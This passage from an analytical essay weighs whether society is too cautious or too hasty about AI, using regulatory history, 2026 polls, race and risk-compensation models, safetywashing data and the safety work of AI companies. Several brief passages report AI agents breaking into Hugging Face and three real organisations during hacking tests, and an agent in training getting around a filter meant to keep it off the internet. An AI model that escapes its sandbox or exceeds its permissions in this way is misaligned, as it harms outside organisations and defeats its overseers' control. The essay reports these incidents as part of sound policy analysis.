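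The same difference in visibility distorts any count of past mistakes. Suppose regulators were too strict about 50 technologies and too lax about another 50. If historians notice 40 of the lax cases but only 10 of the strict ones, regulators will seem four times as likely to be too lax as too strict. Strict cases are easy to miss because if nobody develops a drug, there are no patients to study. It's also hard to classify a precaution that worked. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the millennium bug was one possible false alarm for future study. People feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years fixing the problem.

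### Which technologies resemble AI?

An average over all technologies counts hair dye as much as nuclear power. A better forecast would start from technologies that share the features of AI that affect how societies respond. At least three such features seem relevant.

Asbestos spread through buildings over decades, while a company can release an AI model to millions of people in a day. The concluding chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume says that since 2001 the world has become faster at adopting technology and slower at making policy on complex problems. If so, rules for fast-spreading technologies are more likely to come late.

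The second is reversibility. Regulators can withdraw a drug, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that overregulation can also be caught quickly. Their own example of food irradiation suggests that it can take years. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983. Still, the FDA could reverse its decision, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus, or an AI model once strangers have copies of it.

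Who bears the harm also matters. Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, who also stand to benefit, whereas CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Bad advice from a chatbot harms the person who asked for it, but a cyberattack using AI can harm people who have never used it.

These features could matter a great deal even if Barnett is right about technologies in general. Suppose societies are too strict about 70 of every 100 new technologies and too lax about the other 30. Suppose also that 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second combine fast spread, irreversible harm and harm to outsiders. Societies would then be too strict about 14 technologies with all three features and too lax about 18, so the chance that society is too lax about such a technology would be 18 in 32, or about 56 percent, instead of 30 percent. In the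 earlier model of overshooting, a unit of extra caution was worth adding when that chance was above about 42 percent, so the change would reverse the advice. If the combination were equally common in both groups, the chance would stay at 30 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

People who disagree about AI's dangers will also disagree about which features it has, and historical cases can't settle that disagreement. Barnett expects even AIs with goals of their own to work and trade within existing institutions, and he doubts that any single AI could overthrow them. If he is right, AI has more in common with ordinary commercial technologies, and his base rate is a reasonable starting point. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control, or help terrorists start a pandemic, will find Greenblatt's example of gain-of-function research a closer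 match.

The historical cases suggest treating different dangers separately. If societies are too cautious about quick, traceable harms and not cautious enough about unfamiliar or diffuse ones, governments may overregulate chatbots that give bad medical advice while doing too little about AI that could help cause a pandemic. An altruist could then agree with Barnett about most AI rules and still campaign for stricter ones against the rarer, larger dangers.

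## Who is pushing for speed in AI today, and who for caution?

Past technologies don't clearly show whether a new one will meet too much caution or too little, so the corrective argument depends heavily on what people are doing about AI now. "Society" is too broad a term here because the public, AI companies and the governments that could restrain them want different things, and differ even more in their power to get them.

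### Most Americans want AI to slow down

Most American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, which counts against the claim, in Barnett's wording, that most people lean towards acceleration over safety. Of the 5,119 adults whom Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed in February for *Americans and AI 2026*, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent said too slowly, 19 percent said at about the right pace, and 16 percent weren't sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll described in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 71 percent said "too quickly".

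Answers to other questions are less lopsided. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent of adults think AI does more harm than good, 9 percent think it does more good than harm, and 52 percent think it does equal amounts of both. Many people who don't consider AI harmful on balance would therefore still like it to slow down.

Public worry about AI has risen since 2021, but not steadily. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The figure had already reached 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and since then only adults under 30 have become much more worried, going from 42 to 55 percent. In Gallup's polling, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023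 to 31 percent in 2025 before rising again, so a few good years could soften opinion.

Meanwhile, 49 percent of adults use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Three in ten adults think chatbots help their productivity, and one in twenty thinks they hurt it. Someone can consistently use a chatbot and want the whole industry to slow down, because giving up their own would achieve almost nothing and they may fall behind colleagues who keep theirs. But companies respond to customers, so a person who favours caution in a survey can still encourage speed by paying for a subscription.

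Opinion outside the United States varies widely. Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same people. Asians and Latin Americans tend to be more positive, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous. In Britain, AI products make 62 percent of people nervous and excite only 29 percent, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The 32-country average for nervousness is 50 percent. It was 52 percent a year earlier, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The drop may not reflect a change in opinion, because Ipsos surveyed a different set of countries each time.

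These averages also give Malaysia and Britain more weight than they have in practice. A nervous British public has little influence over a company in California, except through the rules for selling AI in Britain.

### What sort of caution people want

Poll answers depend heavily on what the question weighs AI against. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and found that people would rather advance AI than protect the industries it disrupts. Balara (2026) describes a Fox News poll in which American voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The same person could give both answers, since they might not care about saving taxi firms but still want driverless cars checked for safety.

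Few Americans seem to want AI to stop altogether. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Most questions made them choose between a policy and the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The participants had volunteered for online panels and the group has a side in the debate, but other pollsters report similar preferences. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent supported giving the federal government power to block a risky one.

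People can answer these questions without weighing AI against other issues, however. A voter can support independent review and still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. The Fox News poll gets a little closer to priorities, with 40 percent calling federal action on AI regulation "extremely" urgent and another 37 percent "very" urgent, but people can call many issues urgent without ranking them.

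### Jobs and data centres

People mostly give everyday reasons for their worry about AI. In the Pew survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79 percent expected job losses. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent expect AI to make their personal information less secure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49 percent oppose new data centres in their area. Such centres can raise worries about energy costs.

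*Have we already lost?* (2026), a post by a member of the AI safety community, claims that the American public is sceptical of AI for "mundane reasons like power usage and worker displacement" rather than from fear of catastrophe. The post cites no survey for this, and someone who worries about their job might also tell a pollster that they worry about a pandemic. The post still counts public scepticism as a reason for optimism, since voters of both parties seem to want dangerous development to slow down, whatever their reasons.

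One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the AI policies ordinary people want will at best do little about the largest risks and at worst make useful laws harder to pass. Blocking a data centre, for instance, may just move it to the next state. A law against replacing call-centre staff with chatbots wouldn't stop someone from designing a virus with AI. These rules could also use up the political support for regulation if legislators feel they have now dealt with AI.

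Laws meant to address other worries can also make AI safer. If a legislature creates an agency to protect workers, the agency will employ people who understand AI, and the legislature can later give it other duties. A law that slows all AI development would also slow the dangerous parts, whatever its supporters intended. Whether public worry helps an altruist therefore depends more on which laws it leads to than on how worried people are.

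The success of a campaign for caution depends partly on the parties not dividing over AI. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who worked on the Annenberg survey, called the lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking". But 50 percent of employed Democrats in the survey worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans. The survey covered 1,330 adults, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026). A commenter on *Have we already lost?* worries that the division could grow before the 2028 primaries, with at least one party favouring AI. If that happens, a campaign for caution will face organised opposition that it doesn't face now.

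### Why a careful company might still hurry

Companies have two reasons to move faster than is good for society. One is an externality, a cost that falls on other people. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, but skipping the final tests adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. If the company is worth only $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It therefore expects to gain $800 million by releasing early, even though the company and its victims together have an expected loss of $1 billion.

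But other people can benefit too. If the early release also saves users $3 billion more than they pay for it, the world gains $2 billion overall, and a company that waited would be waiting too long. Companies are too fast only if the harms they don't pay for exceed the benefits they aren't paid for. People who expect AI to cure diseases and people who expect it to cause disasters will disagree about which is larger.

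The other reason is rivalry. The best-known model of it is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which we can take to be a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

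A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning without one is worth 1. A rival's win without a disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, because that is its chance of winning without disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake whenever *es* is greater than 0.2, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.2/*e* to prevent this.

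At full enmity, the leader's safety can be no higher than 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80 percent. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, the chance falls to 20 percent. A leader with the original lead can be completely safe only if *e* is 0.2 or less.

Extra teams make things worse because they tend to narrow the lead. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

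When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to the team. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and then the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance when *es* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), or full safety if that is more than 1. The table compares this situation with the one where capabilities are public and the leader is as safe as it can be while still winning.

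| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Average chance if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The paper's most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. Teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to allow for the chance that it is far ahead. This is an argument against publishing exactly how capable each company's models are, but not against publishing the results of safety tests, which 89 percent of Americans in the Verasight survey wanted companies to do.

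In the model, a careful team that catches up with the leader makes the race closer and so more dangerous. It helps only if it gets well ahead, or if the other teams would mind its victory less than another team's. This casts doubt on one of the reasons for optimism in *Have we already lost?*, which is that Anthropic, which many people in AI safety regard as more careful than OpenAI, now makes models about as good as OpenAI's.

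If capabilities vary four times as widely, cutting corners does less to decide the winner, and the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities falls from 67 to 23 percent. Real AI development, unlike the model, has no single finish line. Companies release new models every few months, a company that falls behind can catch up, and an unsafe product can lose customers. The model shows that a race can be far too fast even when every team understands the danger and wants to avoid it, but the 83 percent figure isn't a forecast.

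It also explains why a company might ask for regulation. If a law forced every team to be fully safe, the most capable team would still win, there would be no disaster, and no team would be worse off than in the race. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A more cynical explanation is that large companies like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In the Verasight survey, 43 percent of Americans thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

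### Governments have mostly asked nicely

The US government leans towards speed. In late September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. But it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

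In the race model, an accord like this can help if it lowers enmity or gives each company reason to believe the others are being careful too. But it isn't binding, so a company that thinks it is about to lose can still cut its safety work. Eighty percent of Americans support going much further, with a power to block risky systems.

Some people prefer voluntary arrangements because they worry about overregulation. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* welcomes an executive order that lets companies share their most advanced models with the government voluntarily, but warns that any real risk tempts people to overregulate. Its example is hair braiding, for which many American states require hundreds of hours of training. It argues that no regulation would be better than that. This is persuasive for hair braiding, where the possible harm is minor, but less so for AI, where the harm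 could be much greater.

People can also oppose regulation without underrating AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers and policymakers about AI, describes Dean Ball as one of the field's most thoughtful sceptics of regulation. Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years and calls AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. He also thinks a democratic government is "meant to be reactive", responding to what its people want. Reacting has obvious merits when mistakes are small and frequent, since the government can learn from each one, but it is much riskier when the harm can't be undone. And if most people want AI to slow down, the government may have to do more than it is doing now to meet Ball's own standard.

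American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But *Have we already lost?* notes that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 despite broad public support for the bill.

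The European Union has moved toward both caution and speed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

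### The brakes of 2026

The strongest evidence of caution in 2026 came from the AI companies. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused one part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

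In September, an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in the training and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

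Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Nobody committed unilaterally to the second step, as one would expect from the race model, because a company gives up little of its lead by accepting evaluators but could lose the race by slowing down alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was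 unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These pauses were real sacrifices, since a month's delay is expensive for a company with powerful rivals. But they were mostly short, the companies chose when to end them, and new products kept coming out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Earlier in the year Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A company in the race model would set the same condition.

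### Whose bias needs correcting?

The surveys are strong evidence against the claim that society is biased towards speed if it means that most people want AI sooner than they should, at least in the United States. The claim is more plausible if it means that AI develops faster than most people want because those who want speed have more control over the pace.

The difference affects what an altruist should do. Suppose the actual level of caution is an average of what three groups want, weighted by their influence. The public wants 8 and has 20 percent of the influence, the government wants 6 and has 20 percent, and the companies want 4 and have 60 percent, so the level is 5.2. Persuading the public to want 9 would raise it only to 5.4. Persuading the companies to want 5 would raise it to 5.8. Shifting 20 percent of the influence from the companies to the public would raise it to 6 without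 changing anyone's mind. These numbers are invented, but if the real situation is similar, an advertising campaign about the dangers of AI is probably a poor use of money where most people are already worried. Helping legislators write a good bill, or helping companies make an agreement that each can check the others are keeping, might do more.

This version of the corrective argument still depends on the public being closer than the companies to the best level of caution. Barnett thinks majorities are usually wrong about new technologies, so he would see the public's 63-to-2 preference for caution as evidence for his side. If the public gets more influence, the laws it wants may be too strict.

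Barnett's April 2024 forecast that society would respond strongly to AI risks by default looks better now than when he made it. The public is worried, several governments have passed laws, and leading companies have stopped some of their own work after things went wrong. This counts against the assumption that nobody would react until it was too late.

But the default response is what would happen without safety advocates, who have been active throughout. *Have we already lost?* notes that government AI safety institutes and company safety teams have mostly survived since 2024 and many have grown. If advocates helped to create these institutes and teams, their work is not part of the default. The pauses are better evidence for Barnett, because they followed incidents that would have alarmed any company. But they are also evidence that the response comes after the harm, which would not reassure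 someone worried about a harm that happens only once.

There is less sign of the overshoot that Barnett feared from extra advocacy. It is hard to say that the United States overregulates the most advanced AI when its main national agreement is voluntary, and the EU has just postponed some of its strictest duties. But Barnett gave no date for the overshoot, and he could reply that the heavy rules are still to come. Regulation of nuclear power and drugs became stricter over decades, and the incidents of 2026 have given legislators plenty of reasons to act.

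Barnett co-founded an AI company, so he has a stake in the answer. He recounts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for it. He thinks slowing AI has become a "sacred" value for much of the movement. If he is right, effective altruists may be slow to notice when society has become cautious enough, because the people best placed to tell them would be reluctant to speak up.

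## Does safety work slow AI down or help it along?

Some safety work slows AI down, as the corrective argument assumes, but some speeds it up by making AI easier to sell or by making companies confident enough to release it sooner. Safety work can also reduce the danger without changing the pace, so its effects on pace and risk should be assessed separately.

Many supporters and opponents of an AI arms race assume that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that it is "faster and easier" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, without regard for safety. Supporters of an arms race conclude that safety is a luxury. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes their view that a country which slows down for safety checks makes itself vulnerable. Safety work can clearly slow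 a single release, since a month of tests can delay a model by a month. Its effect over several years is less clear, because customers also want AI that does what they ask.

### Research that also improves the product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method because it is hard to write down exactly what we want from an AI. The method also helped turn models that merely continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT, which follow instructions and are much easier to sell. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the added reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

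In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how far safety overlaps with general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests, of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation in the scores as possible, which was about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other.

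| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Being confident only when likely to be right | 20% |
| Resisting human-written prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | −31% |
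| Not repeating the user's own opinion back to them | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its truthfulness score go up, and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

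Their figures don't show that safety research speeds AI up. A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a test, not that improving the test result makes a model more capable. It may instead mean that the research is unnecessary, because the problem will shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse. The negative correlations point to some of these, although the one for biological weapons follows almost by definition, since more knowledge of biology usually includes more knowledge of dangerous biology.

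The exact percentages are out of date, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues thought that some tests of resistance to trick questions had once measured something distinct from capability but no longer did. Their warning that greater capability brings new dangers has held up better, since only very capable agents could have broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's did in July 2026. *Have we already lost?* judged in early 2026 that none of the most ambitious technical research programmes, which include attempts to understand models by studying their internal workings, had produced major results.

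### Bolder users of safer technology

Even safety research with no commercial use can speed AI up if it makes developers less afraid. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect economists call risk compensation.

*Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model of how safety work affects the capability of AI. Outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and a company then chooses its AI's capability, *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *e* is about 2.718. This chance falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on a world without advanced AI. Its best choice is then *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative.

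Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 2. The company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If safety researchers double *S* to 4 and the company keeps capability at 1, the chance rises to 78 percent. But the company's best response is to raise capability to 3, which lowers the chance of survival to 47 percent, so the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

The company's expected value, the chance of survival times the value of surviving, rises from 1.2 to 1.9, so it isn't making a mistake by its own values, and anyone who shares them should be pleased. Someone who cares much more about avoiding catastrophe, perhaps for the sake of future generations, might set *k* at 10. For them, expected value falls from 6.7 to 6.1. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to worry about safety work mainly for people who disagree with the company about the stakes or the size of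 the danger.

The result also depends on fear having held the company back. One reply to the post argued that AI developers are not holding back much, in which case safety work would not speed them up much. In the example, if nobody knows how to build anything more capable than 1, doubling *S* raises survival to 78 percent. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance that this would change. The pauses of 2026 suggest that it has begun to, and a researcher who supplies the missing safeguards may end such a pause sooner.

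The outcome is worse if the company believes that *S* has doubled when it is still 2. The company then raises capability to 3 anyway, and the chance of survival drops to 22 percent. Safetywashing could do harm in this way even if the research behind it does not make models more capable.

### When rivals also respond

Competition gives developers another reason to offset a gain in safety by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries racing to use a risky technology. The leader can use its best version now, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The laggard can build only a weaker version, which it doesn't yet understand well. Both learn over time, and a country that fully masters the technology wins without risk. In one example, losing to the rival is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and the leader's weaker version has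 a 5 percent chance of causing one.

What the countries do depends on how dangerous it is for each to use the best version it can build. In this example, their behaviour changes at about 17 and 20 percent. Solving the model with the paper's settings, and assuming that the countries settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, gives the following results:

| Risk each time a country uses its best version | What the countries do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
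|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their best if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their best version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both use their best version at once | 11% |
| 6% | Both use their best version at once | 6% |

Research that cuts the risk from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because both countries then stop waiting. After that, every further improvement makes a disaster less likely. The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* says that safety improvements can be "attenuated or reversed" when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies.

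More hostile countries would use their best versions of AI even at higher levels of risk. Safety research therefore has less room to weaken their restraint and is more likely to help. Even so, more hostility never reduces the total danger in the model and often increases it.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe helped create, in which companies compete. Competition in the model can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" that a breakthrough would actually increase risk outside the model. That would require both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. If companies are already building the most powerful AI they can, safety improvements reduce risk.

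Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitude to risk alone didn't explain their choices. We can't infer from an experimental game how large the effect is among AI companies, but the results suggest that teaching developers about the danger won't be enough to stop them cutting corners.

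### Testing, rules and campaigns

Testing can slow AI development or speed it up. Looking for dangerous abilities takes time, and a bad result may stop a release. A good result gives the company a reason to go ahead. Ren and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark also gives developers something to compete on. But if the tests are accurate, they mostly delay dangerous models and let safe ones through, which is better than slowing everything equally.

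Tests can also bring developers' estimates of the danger closer together. That weakens the unilateralist's curse, because a single company is less likely to underestimate the risk badly and go ahead. The forum reply about restraint made this point in defence of technical research generally. According to the reply, much of that research is useful for showing people how high the risks are.

Regulation can slow AI directly, by requiring a licence or banning a kind of training. Other rules change how companies respond to safety research. Suppose a law allows each model at most a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and researchers then find a way to halve the risk of every model. Companies can now build more powerful models until the risk is back at 1 percent. If they do, the research has sped up AI without making it safer, though the law has kept the risk from rising. If the law instead limited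 how powerful models could be, the same research would halve the risk.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that governments are unlikely ever to set an accurate limit on risk. Its author, who works on AI safety, expects companies to run roughly a 10 or 20 percent risk of an AI takeover each year. A government that believed this would take much more drastic action than negotiating the percentage. Regulators are more likely to require particular precautions. They have to choose these in advance and be able to check them, and companies will lobby to weaken them. Such rules could slow AI considerably while doing little for safety, or add some safety with almost no delay.

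Public campaigns affect the pace of AI mostly through the laws and company decisions they bring about. They can also speed AI up unintentionally. If campaigners convince a government that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow other governments, it may decide to build that AI first. Campaigners for caution therefore have to explain why winning the race wouldn't make a country safe, as well as why the technology is dangerous.

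### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could make things worse even without risk compensation. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. You shouldn't give it to her, because she will then fall from a greater height.

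Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

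It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this argument to every precaution. Sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, doesn't allow them to become more dangerous.

One optimistic reply they consider is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction doesn't, and that even if the two are evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. Another reply is that we could limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They think the same problems apply, but accept that some measures do both, as handles on a cliff make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

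The third reply is that we should look at the whole future and not just the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack hits 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you obviously should save it. They object that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that a small early failure might help to prevent them. AI that seems safe might also attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner.

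The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year, and a failure does as much harm as AI's power at the time. Without safety measures, the chance of a first failure is 20 percent each year, and with them it is 5 percent. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, safety measures reduce the expected harm of the first failure from 3.4 to 2.0. With the measures, any failure comes later and does more damage on average, but there is a 60 percent chance that none happens. If the dangerous period lasts a hundred years, a failure is almost certain either way, and the measures raise the expected harm from 5 to 19.

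The argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects AI to keep getting more dangerous without limit and safety never to catch up. But that person has little reason to want faster AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention banning some AI research, limiting hardware, and moving away from certain kinds of safety work as possible responses. At most, their argument favours stopping AI development over doing safety work that helps it continue.

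### Waiting for a warning

A related political argument is that visible accidents may restrain a technology more than campaigners can, as many people think they did with nuclear power. If safety work prevents the small accidents but not the largest one, it may remove the warnings that would have made governments act. But the same premise could lead people who want rapid progress to support safety measures now, to avoid a disaster that turns the public against AI for decades.

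The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because American orders for reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Accidents at power stations also didn't end the competition to build nuclear weapons, and that competition is the closer comparison if governments come to see AI as essential to their security. The AI incidents of 2026 led companies to pause, but mostly for weeks. A worse accident might lead to a longer pause, or to a hurried law aimed at that particular failure.

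An accident might also be large, and the people it harms will not have agreed to serve as a warning. A test that catches a model trying to deceive its developers can provide some of the same evidence without harming anyone. The test may frighten the public less, but publicising the results seems a better response to that than no longer preventing accidents.

### Safety researchers inside AI companies

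People worried about AI have also helped to build it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as a central aim, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Commenters disputed how much this matters, noting that many safety organisations have no tie to Anthropic and that outsiders are important in policy.

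There is a reasonable case for doing safety work inside an AI company. Redwood Research notes that valuable employees can threaten to quit, know which precautions would reduce risk with the least disruption, and can see whether the company keeps its promises. Suppose a company will accept a 10 percent slowdown for safety, and each available precaution slows it by 10 percent and halves the risk. If a researcher finds equally effective precautions that slow it by only 5 percent each, and their effects are independent, the company can adopt two and cut the risk to a quarter at the same pace. It could also adopt just one and go faster. Staff who have some power can push for adopting both.

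A careful company that gets further ahead may also be able to spend more of its time on safety. Redwood Research agrees but thinks this effect is weaker than one might expect, because discoveries soon spread to rivals through products, new employees and conversations at parties.

It is also uncertain whether a careful company reduces the danger by catching up with a reckless one. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a closer race is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that the opposite can be true when the competitors are very hostile and the laggard has a decent chance of winning by cutting corners. Catching up then makes the laggard safer, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better.

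The case against working inside an AI company is that it may change its employees more than they change it. *Have we already lost?* warns that profit or status could distort Anthropic's reasoning, and notes that the company has weakened its safety policy. Some people in the field are confident that the world would be safer if the leading AI companies, especially OpenAI, had never existed. Nobody can test this, and other companies might have built similar models a little later with fewer safety staff. But supporters of the corrective argument wanted that delay, so they can't count all of a safety-minded AI company's work as a correction for speed.

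### Lower risk at the same pace

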